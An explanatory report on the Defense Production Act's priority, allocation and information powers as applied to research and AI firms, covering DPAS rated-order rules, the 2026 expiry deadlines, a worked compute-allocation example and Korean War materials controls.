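# The Defense Production Act's Information and Priority Powers over Research Firms

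## The Act, its surviving titles and its expiry date

The Defense Production Act of 1950 ("the Act") is a U.S. federal law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other work, allocate scarce materials and facilities, pay companies to expand production, and compel them to supply information. Congress wrote the Act with factories in mind, but it covers services as well as goods, and presidents have since applied it to drug makers, laboratories and developers of artificial intelligence. In October 2023, President Biden used the information power to make AI companies report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the priority power against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

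### Seven titles, of which three remain

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the Truman administration could meet the war's industrial and economic demands. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, traces many of its provisions to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. (Levin is an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for Congress.)

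A title is a main division of a statute, and the original Act had seven. Title I dealt with priorities and allocations, Title III with expanding production, and Title VII with definitions and general provisions. The other four reached much further into the ordinary economy. Title II let the president requisition property, Title IV authorized price and wage ceilings, Title V provided for settling labor disputes, and Title VI authorized controls on consumer and real estate credit. As the war wound down, Congress let Titles IV and V lapse on April 30, 1953, and Titles II and VI on June 30.

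Because of those lapses, the government can no longer use the Act to requisition a research company's property, though it can still require the company to put government orders first. A separate section now forbids wage and price controls that Congress has not authorized in advance. The same section bars the government from compelling any private person to help produce chemical or biological warfare capabilities, which is one of the few places where the Act deals directly with the content of scientific work.

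Congress gave oversight of the Act to the banking committees because of the Act's economic focus. Their successors, the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, still oversee it, rather than the armed services committees.

Title I is the strongest of the surviving titles. It allows the president to require a company to accept a contract deemed "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform it before other work. The president may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose. Employment contracts are exempt, so the priority power binds the company but not its individual researchers.

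Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to businesses in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but no company has to accept them. The section on loans lists "nonprofit research corporations" among the possible borrowers, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Before making purchases or paying subsidies, the president must ordinarily determine that the item is essential to national defense, that industry is unlikely to provide it in time unaided, and that the spending is the most practical way to get it. Congress must also authorize actions worth more than $50 million in total under one determination. The president can waive these conditions during a declared national emergency, or on finding that action is necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely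 impair national defense capability.

Title VII contains section 705, which gives the government the power to compel information, along with the Act's definitions and its expiry clause. It also lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies, and gives those companies a legal defense if their cooperation would otherwise break antitrust or contract law. Finally, it lets the government review certain corporate acquisitions through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which operates separately from the rest of the Act.

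### Who exercises the powers

The Act gives nearly all of these powers to the president, who delegates them to departments under President Obama's Executive Order 13603 of March 16, 2012. The law firm Covington calls the order the government's "operating manual" for the Act in *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026). The order divides the Title I power by subject. The Agriculture Department has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation, and Defense has water. Commerce has everything else and also runs the mandatory industry surveys under section 705. Under this division, a drug maker would normally deal with Health and Human Services, while an AI developer, which fits none of the named sectors, would deal with Commerce.

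Executive Order 13603 also allows departments to use Title I only to support programs that one of three secretaries has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The defense secretary decides for military production and space, the energy secretary for energy, and the homeland security secretary for all other national defense programs. A priority order to a research company therefore requires a department with authority over that kind of resource and a written determination about the program behind the order, both of which come from within the executive branch.

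President Trump amended these delegations twice in 2026, both times for energy. The first amendment, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026), let the energy secretary use a power over energy supplies that Commerce had held alone. It also clarified that, under the national energy emergency Trump declared in 2025, an agency head who already holds a delegated power does not have to recommend action to the president before using it. The second, also titled *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (White House, 2026), added the interior secretary on September 8. Each secretary may act independently of the others. Interior issued its own interim rule on energy orders in early December, according to *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (Headwaters Wire, 2026). Neither amendment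 concerns AI, but they show that a president can give a new department these powers with a page or two of text and no vote in Congress.

### What counts as national defense

Almost everything above depends on the phrase "national defense", which the Act defines for itself. Congress has rewritten the definition several times. Levin's testimony gives the wording at each stage:

| Year | What the definition covered or gained |
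|---|---|
| 1950 | Operations and activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other government body "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense", plus work under the Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949 |
| By 1992 | Programs for military and energy production or construction, military assistance to foreign nations, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity" |
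| 1994 | Emergency preparedness |
| 2003 | Protection and restoration of critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Homeland security, and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations |

Energy had entered the Act by another door before 1992. Amendments in 1980 designated it a strategic and critical material subject to Title I.

The 1950 definition in the table was already broad, since a great many agencies are "indirectly concerned" with defense. It depended mostly on which part of the government was acting, while the modern definition depends on the subject of the program. Private companies do most of the work in several of the subjects Congress has added, such as energy and critical infrastructure, and much of that work has no military purpose.

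The Act's definition of "national defense" depends on the program an order supports, not on what the company sells, so it can cover research companies as well as weapons makers. A laboratory that runs tests for an emergency preparedness program could be working for the national defense in the Act's sense, and so could a software company that models failures in the power grid. The Act's definition of a "person" is also broad enough to include a nonprofit institute, since it covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and "any other organized group of persons".

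In practice, orders under the Act need not serve a military purpose. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 priority-rated orders and contracts in just over three months, and used the priority power to build housing and repair electrical systems. In 2022 the Biden administration used Title I to address a shortage of infant formula. These cases are weaker evidence about research, because in each the government wanted faster delivery of a familiar product or service.

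The definition is limited to programs and activity "directly related" to them. A company's private research, which no agency has ordered or funded, fits that definition less clearly than a contract to supply a federal program. The wording does not specify how close the connection must be.

Critics think the Act's definition of national defense is already too broad. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the Act as a tool that administrations of both parties use to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Some members of Congress objected more narrowly when the Biden administration spent Title III money on clean energy. Other members, however, urged faster use of the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a Senate bill in the current Congress would add housing to the definition. Congress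 could narrow the definition at any time, but the amendments that Levin lists have so far widened it.

### The sunset clause

Congress has never made the whole Act permanent. Under the sunset clause in Section 717, most of the Act's powers end on a set date unless Congress changes it. Congress has renewed provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Some renewals lasted one year and others five or six. The last long renewal, part of the annual defense authorization law for fiscal year 2019, ran to September 30, 2025.

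Congress has let the Act lapse twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, included all the fighting of the Gulf War, and Congress later covered the gap with a retroactive authorization. The Act lapsed again in October and November 2025. Congress ended that lapse with Public Law 119-37, which extended the Act to January 30, 2026. In December 2025, the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2026 moved the expiry date to September 30, 2026.

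The Defense Production Act's current expiry date, December 11, 2026, comes from a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which Trump signed on September 2, 2026. Section 2004 of that law, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in section 717(a) of the Defense Production Act. The House took up this text, as Senate amendments, the day before Trump signed the bill. The White House's notice of the signing, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), gives December 11 as the end of the funding and does not mention the Defense Production Act by name.

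No later renewal appears to have become law as of December 5, 2026, which leaves the Act six days from expiry. Its renewal is now tied to the budget. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that another stopgap funding law was the most likely outcome, perhaps lasting until February or March. Such a law could also extend the Act, as September's did, but one that only continued funding would leave the expiry date in section 717 unchanged. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, pending in the House, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031.

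If December 11 passes without an extension, four sections stay in force because Congress exempted them from the sunset clause:

- the section that restricts wage and price controls and compelled work on chemical or biological weapons
- the limited immunity from liability for people who comply with the Act's rules
- the provision for voluntary agreements
- the review of certain corporate acquisitions

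Title I's priority and allocation powers and section 705 are not on the list of provisions that survive expiry. During a lapse, a research company would thus keep its protections, but the government would lose its authority under the Act to issue new compulsory orders or demand information. The expiry date therefore matters to anyone planning to rely on the Act in an emergency. The two recent lapses lasted until Congress acted, which took about ten months in one case and some weeks in the other.

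### The Act in use in 2025 and 2026

Presidents have continued to use the Act despite uncertainty about its expiry date, at least where Title III money is concerned. Congress put about $952 million into the Title III fund over the ten fiscal years from 2010 to 2019. Since fiscal year 2020 it has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act's activities, $10 billion of it in a single pandemic relief law. In March 2025 Trump invoked Title III to increase domestic mineral production. The Defense Department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes roughly $30.4 billion, more than twice that $13.1 billion. Of this, $6.8 billion is for the supply of critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials, and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Congress has not yet finished that year's spending bills.

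The waiver has meanwhile come into regular use. In February 2026 Trump waived most of the usual Title III conditions for military supply chains, including those for aircraft and drones, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register (2026). On April 20 he issued five more determinations waiving them for power grid infrastructure, large-scale energy projects, natural gas, coal and petroleum, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid*.

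In June, Trump invoked the Act, again over munitions, in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. By October, the administration had directed money under the Act to a pipeline that would carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, and had said that further funding would raise refinery output and lower prices for drivers, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Experts who spoke to CBS News for *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* were skeptical that it would.

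## How a priority-rated order works

A company ordinarily cannot refuse a Title I order, though it can decline Title III money. The authority for these orders comes from section 101(a) of the Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*. It allows the president to require that work on contracts deemed "necessary or appropriate" for national defense "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order", and to require "acceptance and performance" of those contracts "by any person he finds to be capable of their performance". Section 101(a) also grants the allocation power, which the government used mainly during the Korean War.

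Lawyers can read the duty to accept a rated order in two ways, because it exists "for the purpose of assuring such priority". On a narrow reading, it only stops a company from avoiding the priority requirement by refusing the order, so it is limited to what the company already sells. On a wide reading, the government can make a company take on any work it is capable of doing.

Since 2009, the Act has required each department that holds the priority power to publish rules for using it. Agencies most often use the Commerce Department's rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs DPAS, revised the rules in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024).

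### Who can rate an order, and what it must contain

A federal agency may rate an order only if the order supports an approved program, meaning one with the required written determination, and the agency has rating authority from Commerce. Commerce has given standing authority to five agencies: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the rest of the government. A private company may place a rated order only if it has received one itself or has explicit permission.

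Each approved program has a code, such as A1 for aircraft, A2 for missiles and space, A7 for electronic and communications equipment, and N6 for countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The 2024 list has no code for artificial intelligence or for research in general, so an agency ordering research has to use the code of the program the research serves. A Pentagon order for software testing might go under A7 or C9 ("Miscellaneous"). The code doesn't affect an order's rank, because all approved programs have equal status.

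Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a rated order must contain four things:

- a rating, made up of the symbol DO or DX and the program code, such as DO-A1
- a specific delivery date or dates
- the written or digital signature of someone authorized to sign rated orders
- a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the recipient must follow the DPAS rules

A priority-rated order needs a specific delivery date, and "immediately" or "as soon as possible" does not count. This requirement causes little trouble for a factory, but it makes some research hard to order, because a laboratory can promise a thousand test runs by June 30 much more easily than a discovery. Agencies that want a continuing service can sign a general contract and then send separate orders under it. Each order needs its own delivery date and takes priority from the day the supplier receives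 it.

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must answer in writing and give reasons for any rejection. An order for emergency preparedness can set a limit as short as six hours if the disaster has already happened, or twelve if it is imminent. If the supplier accepts and later finds that it will be late, it must immediately tell the customer why and give a new date.

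A supplier that thinks the rules are unfair to it can ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception. Commerce has 25 working days to respond, so its answer may come after the supplier's deadline for accepting the order.

### When a firm must refuse, and when it may

A firm must accept every rated order it receives, whatever other work it has already taken on, but it must refuse a delivery date that it cannot meet. It must also refuse a DO order if the date would interfere with any rated order it has already accepted, and a DX order if the date would interfere with a DX order it has already accepted. A conflict with ordinary commercial work is not a reason to refuse. When a firm refuses, it must offer the earliest date it can manage, so the usual result is a later delivery.

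A firm *may* reject a rated order outright on any of five grounds, provided that it does not discriminate among customers:

- The buyer will not or cannot meet the firm's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for an item the firm does not supply or a service it does not perform.
- The order is for something the firm makes, acquires or provides only for its own use, and it has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
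- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.
- Accepting or performing the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act.

The own-use ground for rejecting an order could matter a great deal to research companies. The DPAS rules use "item" to mean industrial resources, which include services and facilities. A company that runs a computing cluster only for its own experiments, and has not rented any of it out for two years, therefore seems able to reject an order for time on it. But if it has sold some capacity within the past two years, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of its production that it sold, whichever is greater.

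A firm may reject a rated order if the government refuses to sign its standard contract, as long as the firm holds its other customers to the same contract. It is less clear whether limits on how a customer may use a product count as terms of sale, a question that came up when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in 2026.

All these grounds for refusal apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Commerce can remove them in a particular case without going back to Congress. A firm would then have to argue from the statute itself, under which the duty to accept is still disputed.

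That dispute is mostly about new products. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) treats priority access to an existing product as well established and notes that defense agencies use it regularly, including for software and IT services. The power to make a company supply something it does not already make is largely untested. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Department of Homeland Security have interpreted the Act as granting this power. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on, thinks Congress should have stated the power clearly if it meant to grant it. Companies' ability to reject orders for "an item not supplied" gives Baker's reading some support, but Commerce can override that ground for rejection.

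### Passing the rating to suppliers

A firm that accepts a rated order must place rated orders of its own for whatever it needs to fill that order. In Commerce's example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must also mark its order for the system's semiconductors DO-A3, and the chip supplier must do the same with its own suppliers. A firm can skip the rating on purchases below $125,000, or below half of a standard federal purchasing threshold if that is higher, provided it can get timely delivery without the rating.

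A rating covers only some of what a research firm might want to buy. The firm may not use it to get more supplies than it needs or to get them earlier than it needs them. Employment contracts are exempt, so the firm cannot use a rating to hire more scientists. It also needs special authority to use a rating for expanding its plant, for production equipment, or for computers "when not used as production items". But it must use the rating when it buys services needed to fill the order. A laboratory with a DO order could therefore send a rated order to a cloud company for rented computing, but would probably need permission before using the rating to buy its own servers.

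Ratings have no legal force outside the United States. The Defense Department has arrangements with other governments that let it request priority delivery from companies in their countries. The 2024 rule lists 16 such countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands but not Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

### When rated orders conflict

A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO and unrated orders. But the supplier has to change its schedule only if it cannot otherwise meet the rated order's delivery date.

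Commerce gives the example of a firm that has a DO order due on June 3 and then receives a DX order due on July 15. If the firm can meet both dates, it keeps its schedule and delivers the lower-ranked DO order first. If it can meet only one, the DX order takes priority.

When two accepted orders of the same rank conflict, the firm fills the one with the earlier delivery date first. If they are due on the same day, it starts with the one it received first. Commerce can also issue a directive, which outranks even a DX order on the terms it sets. A firm that still cannot resolve a conflict should ask for "special priorities assistance", in which the agency that placed the order, or Commerce, intervenes to resolve it.

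An agency can also raise an order's priority after placing it. If it adds a DO rating to an ordinary contract, or changes DO to DX, the supplier must give the order its new preference from the day it receives the change. A research firm that signed a commercial contract with a federal agency could therefore have to put that contract ahead of its other work months later.

### How research counts as a service

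The priority power covers research mainly as a service. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes services as "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" several kinds of activity, including the use, production or "development" of an industrial resource or a "critical technology item".

A critical technology item is any material that employs, uses or derives from a critical technology, which includes any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defense. "Materials" includes products and components, as well as technical information ancillary to their use. If a president designated a kind of AI system as a critical technology, work to develop products based on it would be a "service" under the Act.

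The government may not need the designation. In 2009 Congress added a catch-all to the definition of services, covering effort needed for "other national defense programs and activities". That language alone seems to cover research for an approved program.

The definition of services makes it hard to argue that research lies outside the priority power altogether, but it doesn't mean the government can order any research it likes. A rated order can require a contract laboratory that already tests materials for paying customers to do the government's tests first. The definition also covers designing a weapon or training an AI model, but a laboratory that has never done such work can reply that it does not perform that service. Rozenshtein expects the government to rely on the word "development" if it ever orders a company to build something new, and doubts that courts would accept the argument.

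### Missiles, Apollo and routine procurement

The priority power continued after the Korean War in a narrower form. In 1953 Congress kept it for defense production but mostly ended its use to control the civilian market, except where defense needs for a scarce material would otherwise cause serious disruption and hardship. Defense agencies kept rating their orders through the Cold War, and presidents reserved the DX rating for a few urgent programs, such as the Polaris and Minuteman missiles.

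President Kennedy gave the Apollo lunar program the highest priority rating on April 11, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 144. The memorandum cited the Defense Production Act as its authority and covered research and development as well as the finished spacecraft and rockets. Apollo was a civilian program, and Congress did not add space to the Act's definition of national defense until 1970.

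Apollo's DX rating gave its contractors and laboratories priority with their suppliers. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed Apollo's guidance computer, needed electronic parts that military programs also wanted. A DX order for those parts went ahead of DO and commercial orders, but not ahead of orders for other DX programs such as Polaris, whose guidance system the same laboratory had designed. The rating did not provide money or engineers. Apollo also had a very large budget, so it is hard to separate what the rating achieved from what NASA could pay for.

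Today the DO rating is routine, but few programs get a DX rating. The Defense Department puts a priority rating in virtually all of its eligible contracts for goods and services under Commerce's authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). The New York Times reported in 2020 that the department estimated it used the Act about 300,000 times a year. Past uses of the priority power include missile defense, the B-2 bomber, the presidential aircraft and armored vehicles built to withstand mines.

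Other departments have used the power much less, sometimes for civilian purposes. In 2001 the government used it to get natural gas to utilities facing blackouts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used Title I at least 73 times between March 2020 and September 2021, including for vaccine contracts.

The large number of military orders shows that companies are used to ratings and that the system can run without much conflict. It is weaker evidence that the government can force an unwilling firm to comply, because most of these orders go to companies that wanted the contract anyway.

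### Penalties and the liability shield

A person who willfully breaks Title I or its rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress set those limits in 1950 and has not changed them. They apply to all of Title I, including the ban on stockpiling designated materials in the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*. For military orders, the government may also be able to use the Selective Service Act, which has its own priority provisions. Violating them can bring a fine of up to $50,000 or up to three years in prison, according to the Energy Department's version of the priority rules, reproduced by FindLaw.

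Even the higher fine would mean little to a large company. The prison term matters more because it falls on individuals, and so does the government's ability to seek a court order requiring compliance. *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, a section of FEMA's priority rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides for such an injunction alongside the criminal penalties.

The Act also protects companies that have to break promises to other customers in order to put a rated order first. Section 707 shields them from damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with the Act's rules and orders. The U.S. Code explicitly extends this protection to orders that a court later finds invalid. A firm can therefore comply first and challenge the order later, without having to pay its other customers damages if the challenge succeeds.

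The liability shield does not give a contractor blanket immunity if its product injures someone, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government also does not automatically have to reimburse a contractor for such claims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the government and sought to recover what they had paid to settle veterans' claims.

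Section 707 also protects the buyer. A firm may not charge higher prices or impose different terms for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but it does not have to offer a discount.

### A worked example

Suppose a research firm tests AI models on a cluster of 1,000 chips. In June it has 30,000 chip-days available, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. Customer A has booked 15,000 and needs its results by June 30. Customer B has booked 9,000 but does not need its results until July 31. The firm's own research takes the remaining 6,000. Both customers pay $50 per chip-day.

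In early May the Defense Department sends a DO order for 12,000 chip-days of the same kind of testing, with results due on June 30. The department accepts the firm's standard contract and price. The firm's cluster is full, but none of the work on it is rated, so the firm cannot reject the order for lack of capacity. It also cannot claim that it does not perform this service. It has to accept the order and make 12,000 chip-days available.

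| Work | June plan before the order (chip-days) | June plan after the order (chip-days) |
|---|---|---|
| DO order | 0 | 12,000 |
| Customer A | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Customer B | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Firm's own research | 6,000 | 0 |
| Total | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The firm pauses its own research and moves 6,000 chip-days of Customer B's work into July. If the firm has enough capacity in July, Customer B still gets its results on time. Customer A's work stays on schedule because the firm can meet the government's date without moving it. The firm's staff keep their jobs on the same terms, though their managers may well give them different work.

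The government pays $600,000, the normal price. The firm's income for June rises from $1.2 million to $1.5 million because it is selling time it had meant to use itself. Its main loss is a month of research, and neither the order nor section 707 compensates it for that.

If Customer B also needs its work by June 30, the firm must deliver 6,000 chip-days of commercial work late. The DPAS rules rank rated orders against each other but not unrated ones, so the firm has some freedom to choose who waits. Whoever waits bears the loss from the delay and probably cannot recover it from the firm, because of the liability shield. The firm should still choose carefully, because if it delayed Customer A when Customer B had time to spare, Customer A could argue that its loss came from the firm's choice rather than from compliance with the order.

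The firm might avoid the delay by renting 6,000 chip-days from a cloud company. At $50 each, these would cost $300,000, enough that the firm must give the order a DO rating. The cloud company would then have to put the work ahead of its unrated customers if it could not otherwise meet the date. If the cloud company charged $70 per chip-day, the firm would have to absorb the extra $120,000, unless it normally passes such costs on to comparable customers.

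The answer would be different if the firm had already accepted a DO order that needed 25,000 chip-days in June. Only 5,000 would be left, and without outside capacity the firm would have to refuse the new order's June 30 date and offer the earliest date it could meet. If the new order had a DX rating, the firm would have to put it ahead of the earlier DO order, and the government's own work under that order would be late.

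## Allocation and materials control in the Korean War

A priority rating determines which orders a supplier fills first, but not who gets the rest of its output. If a mill can roll 1,000 tons of steel and holds rated orders for 300, those 300 tons go to the government's contractors. The mill can sell the other 700 to anyone, including a maker of garden chairs, even if a power station needs the steel more. The second half of section 101(a) lets the government direct those 700 tons as well. It allows the president to decide who receives materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as the president thinks the national defense requires.

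### What allocation adds

Unlike a priority-rated order, allocation doesn't require a buyer, a product or a delivery date, because the government can use it without buying anything. Current federal rules provide for three forms of allocation. A set-aside requires a supplier to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment limits how much of something a company may use for a particular purpose. A directive requires a company to take, or stop taking, a specific action.

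Section 101(b) contains the limits that Congress set in 1953. The president may not use Title I to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without making two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs for it without "a significant dislocation" of its normal civilian distribution, bad enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The second finding thus depends on whether civilians would be hurt more if the government met defense needs without controlling civilian distribution. Under Executive Order 13603, the responsible secretary makes these findings and the president must approve them.

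Section 101(b) mentions only materials, although section 101(a) also covers services and facilities. Read literally, the law would let the president allocate a service, such as rented computing time, without making either finding that section 101(b) requires for materials. A court might doubt that Congress meant to leave so large a gap.

Departments have also limited themselves by regulation. The Energy Department's rules, reproduced by FindLaw, allow allocation only when priorities cannot secure enough for national defense, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. The rules prohibit retail rationing and bar the department from making any one supplier give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Because a department can rewrite its own rules, these limits offer less protection than the findings in the Act.

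### Three agencies and a shortage of metal

Truman's administration worked under the original 1950 text, which did not require the two findings. It also faced a shortage that priorities alone could not manage. Federal defense purchases took less than one-twentieth of national output before the war and about one-tenth by mid-1951, and the government planned for one-fifth by mid-1952, according to the Department of Commerce's *Annual Report of the Secretary of Commerce* (1951). Steel mills could not simply produce more, because by October 1951 they were already running at 102.9 percent of rated capacity.

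Three agencies shared the work. Truman created the Office of Defense Mobilization in December 1950 to direct the whole effort, and put Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, in charge. Wilson had so much influence over the economy that reporters called him "co-president". Below his office, the Defense Production Administration, created in January 1951, set production goals and divided materials among programs. The National Production Authority (NPA), which the Commerce Department had set up in September 1950, wrote the detailed orders and dealt with companies.

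The NPA grew quickly. By June 30, 1951, it had 4,340 staff, 166 of them unpaid, and 105 Commerce field offices acted for it. It also had 397 industry advisory committees, which gave the companies it regulated many chances to influence the rules.

Its first regulation limited how much scarce material a company could keep in stock. Its second set up a general system of priorities. By the same date it had added 73 "M-orders", each covering a particular material, product or service, such as steel, rubber, passenger cars, insect screens, or pig and hog bristles.

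In 1952 the Office of Defense Mobilization's *Summary Statement No. 2*, a secret paper for the National Security Council, explained why the government did more than give some orders priority. Meeting military needs was "relatively simple", because officials could easily identify military orders and put them first. Protecting the civilian industries that defense depended on, such as transport, farming and mining, was harder. Dividing what remained among less essential users was harder still, because their interests clashed. The Defense Department decided what the military required, and the mobilization agencies had to find the materials. If military needs threatened essential industry, the president would decide which to cut.

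### One quarter under the Controlled Materials Plan

The government's main tool was the Controlled Materials Plan, which began on July 1, 1951, and covered steel, copper and aluminum. Most manufactured goods need at least one of these metals, so officials could influence the output of thousands of products by allocating the metals each quarter.

Under the plan, manufacturers first had to estimate, well in advance, how much of each metal they would need for the specific goods they intended to make. For the first quarter of 1952, the NPA sent out forms in early September 1951 and wanted them back by October 1, three months before the quarter began.

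How a company got its metal depended on what it made. Makers of standard goods, known as Class B products, applied to the NPA. Makers of Class A products, which they built to a customer's order, received part of that customer's allotment. Government bodies called claimant agencies requested metal for the parts of the economy they looked after. The NPA's Office of Civilian Requirements, for example, covered local governments, private institutions, shops and ordinary consumer goods.

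Officials then compared these requests with the expected supply and cut them to fit. Manly Fleischmann, who ran the Defense Production Administration, had promised civilian producers 65 percent of the steel they had used before the war. A few weeks later he lowered the figure to 58 percent, as *Time* reported, partly because defense plants were at last reaching mass production. A strike had also reduced the supply of copper. The Department of Commerce's *Survey of Current Business* (1951) gives similar figures for makers of cars, appliances, radios and other consumer products, measured against their average quarterly use in the first half of 1950.

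| Metal | Civilian producers, share of prewar supply (Time) | Consumer goods makers, share of early 1950 use (Department of Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 58% | about 60% |
| Copper | 54% | 45–55% |
| Aluminum | 46% | 35–50% |

Finally, each company used its allotment to order metal from a mill or other supplier, which was supposed to make that quantity available. The company could also put a priority rating on its orders for the other materials and parts it needed to complete its authorized production.

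A hypothetical washing-machine maker that used 1,000 tons of steel, 40 tons of copper and 100 tons of aluminum a quarter in early 1950 would get 600 tons of steel, 20 of copper and 40 of aluminum under allotments of 60, 50 and 40 percent. If every machine still needed the same mix of metals, the shortage of aluminum would hold output to 40 percent of the old level and leave 200 tons of steel unused. The company could make more machines only by redesigning them to use less aluminum and copper. Limits on stocks would also make it hard to save the spare steel for later.

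The cuts varied a good deal by industry. Car makers had a quota of 1.1 million cars for the quarter. Makers of prefabricated metal buildings received 78,000 tons of carbon steel, down 38 percent from 125,000 tons in the third quarter, according to an abstract of Forbes' *Washington* (1951).

It is hard to tell how much of the fall in civilian output came from the plan. Refrigerator production in the months to October was at its lowest since 1946, but factories and distributors had large unsold stocks and customers were buying less. Television production rose by nearly half between September and October, although manufacturers were under the same controls. Output of most major household goods in October was above 60 percent of its early 1950 level, so many manufacturers were producing more than their steel allotments alone would suggest. The Office of Defense Mobilization itself concluded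 that shortages explained the small drop in consumer spending in 1951 "only partly, if at all". The plan also took metal from civilian manufacturers before the military was ready for it. Time magazine reported that defense orders were not yet going out fast enough to make up for the civilian cutbacks.

American officials could not allocate metal in other countries, and the United States imported much of what it needed. In early 1951 it helped set up the International Materials Conference, in which governments agreed on how to share scarce commodities. Its committees recommended national shares of copper, zinc, nickel, cobalt, sulfur, tungsten and molybdenum. The recommended American share stayed close to what the country had bought for itself between 1948 and 1950.

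A company that thought its treatment unfair could ask the NPA for an exception by arguing that a rule caused unreasonable hardship or did not serve the public interest or national defense. If the official in charge refused, the company could go to an Appeals Board. Between April 25 and June 30, 1951, before the Controlled Materials Plan began, the board received 112 appeals and disposed of 58. It granted relief in nine and denied it in 22, and the other 27 were withdrawals or improper appeals. The NPA preferred persuasion to prosecution in its first ten months. It surveyed users of copper, aluminum and maintenance supplies and found "substantial compliance", though it was judging its own program.

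The pressure eased sooner than companies had expected. Steel allotments for consumer goods fell again in the first quarter of 1952, to 50 percent of early 1950 use. The government had planned to cut metals by a further 10 percent in the second quarter, but after deciding to spread the arms program over a longer period, it kept steel allotments unchanged and cut copper and aluminum by only about 5 percent on average, Time reported. That spring, officials were discussing how to relax the plan while keeping the system ready for another emergency.

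### How laboratories fared

Laboratories also needed these metals for instruments, test rigs and experimental parts. They used little compared with a factory, but they could rarely predict an experiment's needs three months in advance. At first they depended on emergency help from the NPA for a substantial share of their metal. This help took so long to arrive that it delayed many research projects, according to Physics Today's *NPA Priority Aid for Labs* (1951).

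The NPA responded with Order M-71, which the Commerce Department announced on June 26, 1951, a few days before the Controlled Materials Plan began. Under M-71, a technical or scientific laboratory could certify its own orders up to a fixed quarterly quota without first applying to Washington.

| Material | Quota per laboratory per quarter |
|---|---|
| Carbon steel, including wrought iron | 5 tons |
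| Alloy steel other than stainless | half a ton |
| Stainless steel | 300 pounds |
| Copper and copper-alloy products | 500 pounds |
| Aluminum | 500 pounds |

A laboratory could also pass part of its quota to a supplier that was building Class A equipment for it. A laboratory that needed more metal could apply to the NPA for a special quota. Five tons of steel would be ample for a chemistry laboratory but far too little for a large particle accelerator, whose magnets could weigh thousands of tons.

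These quotas used very little material. The carbon steel that makers of metal buildings received for the fourth quarter would have filled the quotas of 15,600 laboratories. It therefore made sense to let laboratories certify their own needs instead of having officials examine each request. The NPA treated small users of some other materials the same way. Its December 1951 order on selenium let anyone who used a pound or less a month certify their own needs, and its sulfur order exempted users of less than 20 tons a month.

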